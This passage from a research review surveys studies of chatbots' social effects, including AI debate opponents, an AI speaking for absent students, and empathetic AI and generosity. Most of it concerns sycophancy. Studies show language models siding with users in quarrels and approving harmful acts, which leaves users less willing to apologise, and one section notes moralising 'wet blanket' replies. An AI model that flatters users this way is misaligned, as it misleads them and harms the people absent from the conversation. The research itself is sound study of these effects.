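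The likely reason is that people writing an essay against their own view have to build the other side's case with nobody contradicting it, whereas devil's advocates who face an AI keep hearing articulate arguments for the view they already hold. Devil's advocates reported more understanding after a collaborative discussion than after a debate the AI was trying to win (0.27 SD). The AI's tone made no clear difference to people who defended their own view.

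The figures of 0.74 and 0.53 are very uncertain because the 58 essay writers were split between two tasks. The finding that devil's advocates showed lower understanding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the difference. In the AI group, 17% of devil's advocates never argued their assigned side, which probably weakened any effect of the exercise.

The results for dislike are less dramatic but come from larger groups. Zhu and colleagues measured how much more favourably people rated those who agreed with them on the issue than those who disagreed. This gap narrowed by 0.21 SD more among people who defended their own view than among those who played devil's advocate. But when the researchers combined all the AI conditions, talking with AI reduced dislike no more than writing an essay did.

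There was also a possible downside, as people who defended their own view against the AI ended with lower support for democratic norms than those who wrote an essay for their own view (0.35 SD). Nearly half of all ratings started at the top of that scale, so a fall was much easier to detect than a rise.

The two studies suggest that people who want a chatbot's help in understanding an opponent would probably do better to have it make the opponent's case, and listen to its replies, than to make that case themselves while it argues back. Having the chatbot make the opponent's case is also safer than asking what it thinks of one's own position, because chatbots tend to be sycophantic.

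### Speaking for people who are absent

When a chatbot plays an opponent, nobody on the other side has approved what it says. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *GroupEnvoy* by basing the chatbot on a real discussion. Three Chinese students at Japanese universities introduced themselves and drew up a plan for reducing friction in an international dormitory. The researchers gave the transcript, plan and introductions to a chatbot based on Gemini 3 Pro, which spoke for the three students when groups of Japanese students worked on the same problem. Other groups read the same material as a document.

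Two of the Chinese students later checked the chatbot's 30 replies. One judged 29 of them faithful to what the group had said or would have said, and the other judged 28 faithful. The errors included mixing up the students' life stories and attributing to them ideas they had not discussed.

The trial was tiny, with nine Japanese students using the chatbot and eight reading the document. Both groups became less anxious about dealing with Chinese students, reported understanding them better and were keener to meet them. Anxiety fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot and 0.34 with the document, but none of the differences in change between the groups was statistically significant. The chatbot group also started out more anxious, so it had more room to improve. No group went without the material, so the study can't show how much of the improvement the material caused.

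The interviews are more useful, because they show how such a system might go wrong. Three of the nine chatbot users said they had left it to the AI to imagine the Chinese students' point of view, and one said, "I did not actively put myself in their position." Some also found it hard to picture the individuals behind the chatbot's summaries. Most participants who read the document could imagine the Chinese students as real people, because they had read about each student's experiences.

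### Later encounters with real opponents

Zhu and colleagues invited participants back after two weeks, and 350 completed a second session on a new issue, such as the war in Ukraine or expanding the Supreme Court. At the start of that session, people who had defended their own view against the AI no longer showed the reduction in dislike they had shown in the first. They were now rating a different set of opponents, so the result shows that goodwill towards people on the other side of one issue did not spread to another. We can't tell from it how much of the original reduction lasted, because nobody asked again about the original opponents.

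The devil's advocates, by contrast, had gained nothing on a general measure of perspective taking during the first session, but they scored slightly higher on it when they returned (0.17 SD). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may have forgotten the AI's arguments sooner than the ones they came up with themselves. Little evidence supports this so far, since the researchers had not planned the analysis, about a third of participants did not return, and only ten essay writers were available for comparison. Over the two sessions, the devil's advocates' scores did not rise significantly.

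The other experiments with AI opponents and AI-guided reflection measured effects only on the day of the session. The rewriting experiment by Argyle and colleagues followed participants for longer and found no lasting effect.

Hruschka and Appel came close to testing whether good manners learned from an AI carry over to people. Participants who talked to the listening chatbot copied it and became more receptive in their own messages, by 0.49 SD compared with the firefighter group. In the second experiment, participants then replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. Those who had talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards opponents and, compared with those who had talked to the blunt chatbot, were more willing to talk to them, but their replies were no more receptive than anyone else's.

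In the experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, people did behave differently towards real opponents. This may be because they prepared for a discussion of the same policy that began minutes later, while Hruschka and Appel's participants had to apply a style of conversation to a new subject, with no hint that they should. If so, a short talk with a chatbot prepares people for one particular conversation, and they would need another such talk before the next one.

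None of these studies observed, on a later day, how participants treated someone they disagreed with. The most useful next test would be to bring participants back after a month to discuss the original issue with a human opponent. The opponent would then rate how well the participant listened, without knowing which preparation the participant had received.

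## Advising someone on a quarrel

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel gives it one side of the story, and usually hopes to hear that they behaved well. An AI that just agrees can harm a person who is not in the conversation. If a woman asks whether she was wrong to leave her brother out of a family dinner, and the chatbot assures her that she had every right to, her brother may wait longer for an apology.

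### Measuring approval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measures how often AI engages in "social sycophancy" and how this affects users. Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions, point of view or self-image rather than a factual claim. It is hard to spot because there is no fact to check. For example, a user may write "I think I did something wrong" and get the reply "You did what's right for you", which contradicts what the user said but still flatters the user.

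The researchers gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. People on the forum describe a dispute, and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, readers had voted against the writer. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, a Claude model, a Gemini model and seven downloadable models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done.

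One forum user hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply said the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was "unfortunate" that the park had no bins (quoted in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*).

On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum posts, though the rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. They approved of 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a position. For everyday advice, the paper reports that AI approved of users' actions "49% more often" than people did, which seems to understate the gap. In the paper's chart, human approval is 39% and the models' average is 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. But these rates cover only replies with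 an explicit verdict, and the typical model gave one for 885 of the 3,027 requests.

### Newer models and ordinary apps

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models in April and May 2026 with a method that relies less on the forum being right. They used 1,000 quarrels, each in two versions. One was told by the person the forum had cleared, and the other was rewritten from the opponent's point of view. They showed the model each version separately and asked whether the writer was at fault. If the model cleared both writers, it had probably just agreed with whoever was telling the story.

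Klem and Peters ran the test in the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that developers use. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides.

| Model | Consumer app | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Nearly all research on sycophancy uses developer access, so it may understate how sycophantic three of these four models are with ordinary users. It is unclear why the apps differ from the developer versions. Companies may add instructions to their apps that make the models warmer, but this wouldn't explain why DeepSeek's app did so much better than its developer version.

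These rates probably overstate sycophancy a little, because clearing both people was the only way to answer that both had behaved reasonably. They also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. Still, the test is more reliable than their other measures, which depended on an AI judge that often disagreed with human annotators.

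The instructions an AI receives can greatly change its verdicts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar test with 1,591 quarrels. The AI cleared both sides 19% of the time with an objective persona, 25% with its baseline persona and 63% with a strongly sycophantic one.

The rate was lower in real conversations, at least for one company's models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. A common form of this was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The rate was 18% in conversations where users pushed back on Claude's answer and 9% where they did not. A Claude model also graded the conversations, so these figures depend on its ability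 to recognise sycophancy in Claude models.

Anthropic used these patterns in training, and on a test built from difficult real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. But reducing sycophancy may make a model's replies too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more of these "wet blanket" replies. They may be no better than sycophantic replies at helping a user understand the other person.

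### Imagined dilemmas and real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to test how approval affects users. In two of them, with 1,605 people in total, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas taken from the forum. Forum readers had blamed the writer in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Participants didn't know the forum's verdict, and read either a reply that approved of their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum.

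In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers sought ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Half the participants talked to an approving AI, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and half to a more critical one. In one pair of sample conversations, the approving AI supports a user's decision not to invite their sister to something and praises how they communicated it. The critical AI tells another user that leaving out their brother was unjustified and asks them to consider how he sees it.

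Participants then rated how far they were in the right, from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing something about themselves. The table shows the difference in ratings between the approving and critical AI in points, with the percentage change in brackets where the paper gives one.

| | Imagined, tone of reply varied | Imagined, stated author varied | Real quarrel |
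|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (62%) | +1.55 (43%) | +1.03 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (28%) | −1.04 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For real quarrels, the average rating for being in the right, estimated from the percentages, was about 4.2 after the critical AI and 5.2 after the approving one. Willingness to repair was about 4.9 after the critical AI and 4.4 after the approving one, so even people who had received approval were, on average, slightly inclined to make amends. The effects, estimated from the margins of error, were roughly 0.6 standard deviations on feeling right and 0.25 on willingness to repair. People can apparently become much surer that they are right while remaining nearly as willing to apologise, perhaps because they want to keep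 the friendship whoever was at fault.

The effects were two to three times as large in the first imagined experiment as in the live one. A person reading about an invented dilemma knows only what is on the page, so the AI's verdict makes up much of the evidence. Someone who has fallen out with a sister remembers her tone of voice and their earlier arguments, and probably had a view before the chat began. The live experiment is therefore a better guide to everyday use.

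But it has its own drawback, because nobody outside the quarrel had judged who was at fault. Some participants may have owed no apology, and it could be sensible for them to become less willing to apologise. The imagined cases are clearer on this point, since forum readers had blamed the writer in all of them.

A warmer tone did not change the effect of approval on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Neither did telling them that the reply came from a human rather than an AI, although they trusted the adviser more when they believed it was human. In the debunking experiments, evidence also influenced people just as much when they knew it came from an AI.

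### The missing other person

Approval might reduce users' wish to make amends by keeping their attention on themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. They cite earlier research in which people who focused on themselves were less inclined to make up for harm they had done.

This analysis was exploratory and does not establish that the missing perspective caused the effect. The approving replies also told users they were right, which may be enough to make an apology seem unnecessary. To separate these two possible causes, researchers could test an AI that approves of what the user did but explains at length how the other person may have felt about it.

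A later experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with an approving or a neutral AI. One conversation with the approving AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The neutral AI presented several points of view without taking sides, so the contrast was milder than in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

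Willingness to make amends is also a poor measure of empathy, because someone can understand why their brother is hurt and still think he should apologise first. Stanford, where most of the researchers work, wrote in a summary (2026) that users became "less empathetic", but the main outcomes were whether people felt they were right and whether they intended to make amends.

### Why people prefer the approving AI

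Participants who had discussed a real quarrel with the approving AI trusted it more, rated its replies higher and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as good and honourable, and that an approving reply lets them do so without changing anything. Earlier research found that people judge an algorithm as fairer when its decision favours them.

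Users often don't recognise the approval as flattery. Participants described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied who people were told had written the advice, approval had more effect on those who considered the adviser objective. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign people to see an adviser as objective. But it suggests a particular danger in asking a chatbot to settle a quarrel, since users can take its support as an impartial ruling when they would see the same support from a friend as loyalty.

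People tend to prefer an approving AI even when they could choose a neutral one, so they aren't only avoiding criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an approving, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled, and choose which to continue with. They chose the approving one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

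In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) asked 1,003 people to rate AI replies, at five levels from critical to gushing, to written descriptions of conflicts. Participants trusted the AI most and thought it most competent when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive, and less so when it openly took the user's side and praised them. In personal relationship conflicts, however, the most gushing replies seemed warmer than those one level below.

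Participants in that study judged replies to other people's problems, and flattery is easier to notice when it is aimed at someone else. The two sets of results may also be compatible, because the approving AI that Cheng and colleagues used did not have to be effusive. An AI can side with the user in every quarrel while sounding measured, and users may trust it more when it does. This gives companies a commercial reason to tolerate the behaviour, especially as they train models partly on users' approval.

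### Warning the user

If people mistake approval for objectivity, a warning might help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with an approving AI. Some saw no warning, and the rest saw one of three messages in a banner that stayed above the chat. The mildest said only that the chatbot was an AI, a stronger one warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

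The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 SD and made people slightly less keen to use it again. None of the warnings clearly changed how right people felt or their willingness to repair the relationship. The warnings may have had a small benefit, but the largest consistent with the data is a 0.20 SD fall in how right people felt, about a third of the effect of approval in the original live experiment.

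People may accept that chatbots flatter users in general without thinking that it is happening to them. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood and cared for, and that feeling may be why the approval influences them. It might work better to show users how the AI's verdict depends on who is asking. Users can check this by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as the other person would, though none of these experiments tested whether doing so makes people more willing to apologise.

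### Disputes over the comparison

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the original study's experiments had shown a causal effect, but questioned the human standard the researchers used to call AI sycophantic. In a passage that appears in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng pointed out that people flatter each other too, and that popular online comments may not reflect how people behave in real relationships. Meng also warned that making AI less agreeable could make it seem less empathetic and less useful.

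Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, so no single human standard fits. They had compared AI with uninvolved strangers because users often regard it as impartial, and they obtained similar results when paid online raters replaced the forum. It is still unknown whether close friends would side with the user more or less often. Friends are kinder than strangers on the internet, but they may also know that the user keeps starting the same argument.

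Meng's objection affects the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people. It matters less for Klem and Peters' test, in which a model contradicts itself by clearing both sides of blame. It doesn't undermine the experiments on users, which compared two AIs with each other.

The experiments have a different weakness: the critical AI was not neutral. In the live study, one group talked to an AI that defended them and the other to an AI that found fault with them. Approval may have made people less willing to repair the relationship, criticism may have made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Without a group that received no advice, the half-point difference can't be taken as the harm done by asking a chatbot instead of asking no one.

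People who say they are willing to apologise may not do so. The study's closest measure of behaviour was a set of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. That is a large difference, but apologising in a letter written for researchers is much easier than apologising to a brother in person.

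The participants answered all the questions right after the conversation, so the study can't show how long the effect lasted. A night's sleep or a talk with the brother might have undone it. Independent replication would also help, because the experiments on warnings and repeated use share authors with the original study.

### Advice that changes a moral judgement

Advice can also change how serious an offence seems, and one small experiment did include a later follow-up. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided morality.

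The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though this comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the other four cases hardly changed. The differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks.

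As in the study of antisemitic beliefs, the design does not rule out regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. The comparison cases included both high and low ratings, so any drift there could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that excluded this explanation, but choosing the direction of each argument at random would have been more convincing.

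Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them. The changes in judgement did not reliably carry over to punishment. The chatbots had a modest overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offender, but it had disappeared after two weeks. The cases also involved strangers, whereas someone in a quarrel is judging their own behaviour and has a stake in the answer. The experiment offers early evidence that a chatbot designed to influence moral judgements can change them for two weeks, but it doesn't show that ordinary advice does so.

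### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 US adults. Participants talked to an approving, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions over three weeks, or had no sessions. In the sessions, they discussed choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Including a neutral AI removes one of the main problems with the original experiments.

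At the end of the trial, people with the approving AI were less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD). They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They did not detectably spend less time with others, feel less understood by them, or become less humble about their own opinions. Satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory outcome, so that result deserves less confidence than the results of the trial's main tests.

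The approving AI may have made other people seem less understanding by comparison. In the neutral group, participants felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the approving group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with an approving AI led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD), so they may miss the chance to hear from a confidant who would have told them to apologise.

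The approving AI's advice was also less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other AIs' advice, and participants reported stronger intentions to follow it. Over three weeks, this could lead to many small unkindnesses. But the evidence comes from the participants' own answers, and their friends and relatives could better report whether the participants had apologised to them or stopped returning their calls.

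## Treating someone kindly and seeing whether they pass it on

An AI that sides with the user in a quarrel can harm the other person. But an AI can also be kind without judging anyone, for example by listening patiently while a user describes a bad day. Researchers have begun to test whether people treated this way then treat someone else better.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that people will imitate the AI. A woman who has spent ten minutes with a patient chatbot may be more patient when her brother rings. The other prediction is that the AI's kindness won't change how people treat each other. She may thank the chatbot warmly and feel better, but still be as short with her brother as ever.

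Guingrich and Graziano use "practice" and "relief" for two ways in which conduct towards an AI could affect conduct towards people. Under practice, doing something with an AI leads a person to do more of it with people, and under relief, to do less. The main example is anger. Someone who insults a chatbot might get used to insulting anyone who annoys them, or might vent their anger and then insult people less. With kindness, practice would be the good outcome, because under relief someone who had spent the evening comforting a chatbot would have less comfort to offer a friend.

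Guingrich and Graziano think practice is more likely, partly because research on venting anger in general, rather than at chatbots, has found that it doesn't reduce aggression and can increase it. They also expect carry-over to depend on whether users see the AI as having a human-like mind, since people who think of a chatbot much as they think of a person should bring the same habits to both. They later examined the role of human-likeness in a trial of the companion chatbot Replika, which the next section covers.

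### A warm AI against a cold one

Shi, Yin and Teng found support for imitation in six experiments, reported in *Empathetic AI Encounters* (2025). Participants encountered an AI that showed either high or low empathy. One experiment used a live conversation, and another used incentives, which usually means that participants' decisions involve real money. Participants who encountered the high-empathy AI were more inclined to donate, donated more and were more willing to volunteer than those who encountered the low-empathy AI.

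The researchers propose that an AI that responds with empathy seems more human, so people learn from its example, feel more empathy themselves and become more generous. Giving the AI a human name and icon strengthened the effect, as expected if this explanation is right. But the researchers did not randomly assign how human the AI seemed to each participant, so the evidence that high-empathy AI increased giving is stronger than the evidence for why it did. The abstract reports significant increases but not their size, and for volunteering, the study measured only intention.

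As with the comparison of approving and critical AIs in quarrels, the difference could be due to the kind replies, the indifferent ones, or both. Someone who describes an upsetting experience and gets an indifferent reply might well feel less like helping a stranger.

In the invented figures below, participants can give away part of a $5 bonus. The warm group gives 50 cents more than the cold group in every case, but the reason for the difference varies.

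| What is happening | Warm AI | Neutral conversation | Cold AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth increases giving | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Coldness reduces giving | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Both reduce giving, coldness more | $1.80 | $2.00 | $1.30 |

An experiment with only a warm group and a cold group cannot show whether warmth makes people kinder or coldness makes them less kind. The difference matters because few people would choose to confide in a cold chatbot. If coldness accounts for the whole effect, a company that made its chatbot warmer would avoid some harm but would not make its users kinder than they were before using it.

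### Bidding minutes to help a stranger

In *Spillover of Empathy*, Che, Fan and Meng (2026) registered a trial that adds the missing group. Participants have a ten-minute text conversation with an AI. A third discuss a recent personal experience with a high-empathy AI, a third do so with a low-empathy AI, and the rest talk about a neutral topic. Afterwards, the researchers measure how long each person is willing to spend helping another participant with a writing task, and how good the help is.

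People might exaggerate if simply asked how long they would help, so the researchers use a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists designed so that people do best by answering honestly. Each participant states the longest time they would spend, X, from 0 to 15 minutes. If the writing task is selected, a computer may draw a random time, P, from the same range. The participant helps for P minutes if X is at least as large as P, and otherwise doesn't help at all.

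Suppose someone is willing to help for up to 10 minutes and says so. If the computer draws 6, she helps for 6 minutes, and if it draws 12, she does nothing. Saying 14 to look generous would change the outcome only for draws between 10 and 14, when she would have to help for longer than she wanted. Saying 5 would change it only for draws between 5 and 10, when she would no longer help even though she was willing to. Her answer decides whether she helps but not for how long, so she gains nothing by misstating it.

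The stated maximum is therefore a measure of willingness, and it is larger than the time people can expect to give. If the task goes ahead and every draw from 0 to 15 is equally likely, the expected time is:

expected minutes = X² ÷ 30

Someone who says 10 can expect to help for about 3.3 minutes, and someone who says 15 can expect to help for 7.5. Even so, the answer can take up participants' time, so it is better evidence of prosocial behaviour than a rating of how helpful they feel, provided they understand the rule.

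The quality of the help will be harder to interpret, because only people who complete a helping task get a score. For example, 40 people might help after the neutral conversation, with an average quality of 7 out of 10. After the conversation with the warm AI, 40 similar people might help just as well, while another 20 who are more reluctant also help, averaging 5. The overall average would fall to 6.3, even though nobody became less helpful and more people received help.

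The neutral conversation differs from the other two in its subject as well as in the AI's warmth. Recalling a personal experience might itself make people more or less generous, so if the warm and cold groups both offered more time than the neutral group, the subject could be the reason. A fourth group that wrote about a personal experience but received no reply would help separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the AI's warmth.

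Che and colleagues plan to include 150 to 200 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 to 0.32 SD. That may be too few to answer the question the trial was designed for, which is whether warm AI, cold AI or both have a different effect from a neutral conversation. If the effects of warm and cold AI differ by 0.3 SD and the neutral conversation falls halfway between them, the trial could detect that difference but miss the two 0.15 SD differences from neutral, which would take about 700 people per group to detect.

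Participants can also donate up to 150 bonus tokens to a non-profit, which will allow a rough comparison with the earlier experiments. The trial was due to end on 2 September 2026, but its registration, last updated in May, lists it as in development and gives no results. Participants make all their decisions soon after the conversation, so even a clear result would not show whether they were kinder the next day.

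### When human-like AI lowers the view of people

An AI that seems emotionally skilled may also make people less considerate. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that people usually see an AI as much less human than a person. They argue that this gap narrows when the AI appears to understand emotions, because people then see the AI as more human and other people as less human.

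The table shows the results of three of their five preregistered studies, in which participants learned about an AI or robot with greater or lesser emotional ability.

| What participants saw | Participants | Outcome | Greater emotional ability | Lesser emotional ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot dancing or doing parkour | 195 | Support for harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7 | 3.04 | 2.64 |
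| An article on AI's emotional abilities or its limits | 280 | Chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about Amazon's treatment of workers | 65% | 52% |
| A description of a customer service AI | 331 | Gave a $0.25 bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff | 37% | 50% |

The last result is the most similar to the donation experiments, but it is in the opposite direction. Participants who read about the more emotionally skilled AI rated it as more human (38.6 out of 100, against 28.1) and rated a human operator as slightly less human (83.7 against 88.3). Fewer of them gave away their bonus, by 13 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 24 points.

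The change in how human the operator seemed also probably explains little of the difference in giving. Kim and McGill estimated the effect through the two ratings at 0.03, compared with 0.54 for the whole difference. The descriptions may have contributed too. Participants who read about the less skilled AI learned that it would save customers from repeating themselves when they reached a human operator. This may have made them think of the staff just before deciding whether to donate to them.

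Two other studies support the theory better. In the first, which had 651 participants, reading about an AI therapist lowered their view of people in general by 0.21 SD compared with reading about a simple survey program. Reading about an AI that was good at medical diagnosis had no detectable effect, so emotional skill seems to matter more than intelligence. In the second, participants who saw the dancing robot thought less of people than those who saw it do parkour, but the result reversed when the researchers said the robot also had X-ray and infrared vision. An obviously inhuman ability seems to stop people from judging humans and machines by the same standard.

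Shi and colleagues found that people gave more when an AI seemed more human, while Kim and McGill found that they gave less. One possible reason is that Kim and McGill's participants only watched or read about a machine, so they received no kindness they could copy. The recipients also differed. People may feel that customer service staff need less help when an AI can handle upset customers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in a supplementary study people also gave less to a humanitarian charity after seeing a human-looking AI. Researchers could test the first explanation by having some people talk to a warm AI and others read a description of it, then offering everyone the same chance to give.

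### Comparing AI with human help

In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025), 158 people solved a difficult language task with either a human or an AI assistant. They then played dictator games, in which one person decides how to share money with another who has no say. Working with the AI made participants less prosocial, but only if they identified as female. The researchers' analysis suggests that these women trusted the AI's goodwill less.

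This result needs replication before anyone relies on the difference between the sexes. If half the participants were women, each group had about 40 women, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.63 SD or more. Significant effects found in small samples also tend to be overestimates.

Customers' generosity may depend partly on what they think the AI is for. NTU, a university in Singapore, describes field and online experiments on AI in shops (NTU, 2026). When businesses presented the AI as a way to improve customers' wellbeing, such as by making shopping less stressful, willingness to donate or volunteer returned to about the level in shops run by people. Explaining the AI this way would be an easy remedy if the effect lasts beyond the visit.

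As with the harsher caption ratings described at the start, these studies can't separate harm done by the AI from the benefit of human company. They can help an employer decide whether to replace a person with a machine, but deciding how warm to make a chatbot requires a comparison between chatbots.

### Kindness that goes to the machine

People can feel empathy for a chatbot. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy on Human Prosocial Behavior Toward Chatbots* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues had 244 people label 20 pictures with a chatbot's help, for instance deciding whether an image showed a cat or an owl. The chatbot labelled the first 12 correctly and the last eight wrongly, then apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better.

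The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had a human-like identity, how much emotion it expressed and whether it used non-verbal cues such as emoticons. Each feature made participants more likely to offer it emotional support. A human-like identity and more emotional language also increased their empathy for the chatbot and their intention to help it with its work. Participants' empathy predicted how they treated the chatbot.

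None of this is evidence of carry-over, because participants were kind only to the chatbot and had no chance to treat another person well or badly. The results fit the imitation theory, in which empathy for a machine is a first step towards kindness to people, but they fit equally well with the prediction that the kindness goes no further. Li and colleagues wanted to know what makes people help chatbots, and did not set out to test which prediction is right.

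One experiment with virtual robots, *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior*, measured behaviour towards both robots and humans. Participants watched a scene from different robots' points of view, which changed how they behaved towards a robot but not how they behaved towards a human. Taking a robot's point of view is very different from receiving sympathy from a chatbot, but the result is a reason not to assume that concern for machines extends to people.

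### Habits learned from machines

The idea that how people treat machines could affect how they treat each other is older than today's chatbots. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues had computers teach people and evaluate their performance. They found that people responded to the computer itself as a social being, rather than just as a stand-in for its programmer. Manoli and Pauketat, writing for the Sentience Institute, call the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another "moral spillover". One of their examples is children extending their moral concern from a live dog to a robot dog, whereas carry-over would have to run the other way, from the machine to the living being.

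A 2019 experiment by Velez and colleagues, described by Guingrich and Graziano, tested whether people pass on a partner's generosity to a stranger. The 184 participants played a video game with a partner they believed to be either a person or a computer. They then exchanged money with a stranger in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by exploiting the other. People who thought a generous partner was human were more generous to the stranger, while those who thought the partner was a computer expected less in return from the stranger and gave less.

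This is evidence against the idea that people automatically pass on a machine's kindness. But a computer-controlled player in a video game says little and seems to have no feelings, whereas a modern chatbot can respond to a person's troubles in detail. If passing on kindness depends on whether the machine seems to have a human-like mind, the result might be different with a chatbot. The experiments with mixed teams of people and AI mentioned earlier have shown that an AI's language can spread into the way team members talk to each other.

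With children, the concern is usually rudeness. In the study of 18 families with voice assistants, one parent said their son shouted when he felt ignored because he expected people to respond to that tone as Google did. The parent could be right, but children also shouted at their parents before voice assistants existed. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues as further evidence that the way children speak to an assistant can carry over to how they speak to their parents. As they describe them, both studies are about how children talk, and neither shows that a child who is rude to a machine becomes less willing to share or help.

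Companies have changed how assistants respond to abuse. In 2010, Siri answered a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", and later versions refused to respond. Guingrich and Graziano favour designs that discourage cruelty, but they acknowledged in 2024 that data on the psychological effects of such AI were largely missing. To test such a design, researchers could randomly give some families an assistant that ignores rude commands and others an ordinary one, then record how the children speak to their siblings when the assistant is off.

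## Keeping someone company for weeks: the randomised trials

People who confide in a chatbot often go back to it the next evening, so a companion chatbot (one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) may have effects that a single session could not reveal. If it replaces friends, or makes someone more willing to see them, the change would probably take weeks to appear.

Most of the evidence comes from five randomised trials that lasted two to six weeks. Their comparison groups differ, so "no effect" means something different in each trial.

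### Replika or word games

For their 2025 trial, Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 people online and randomly assigned them to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted with the companion app Replika and the other played word games such as Wordle, both for at least ten minutes a day. The games were a good comparison because they are also solitary, involve typing words and reward people for coming back each day. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week.

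The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health scale, which covers topics such as friendships, family relationships and belonging. They also gave similar answers when asked how much the task had helped or harmed their relationships.

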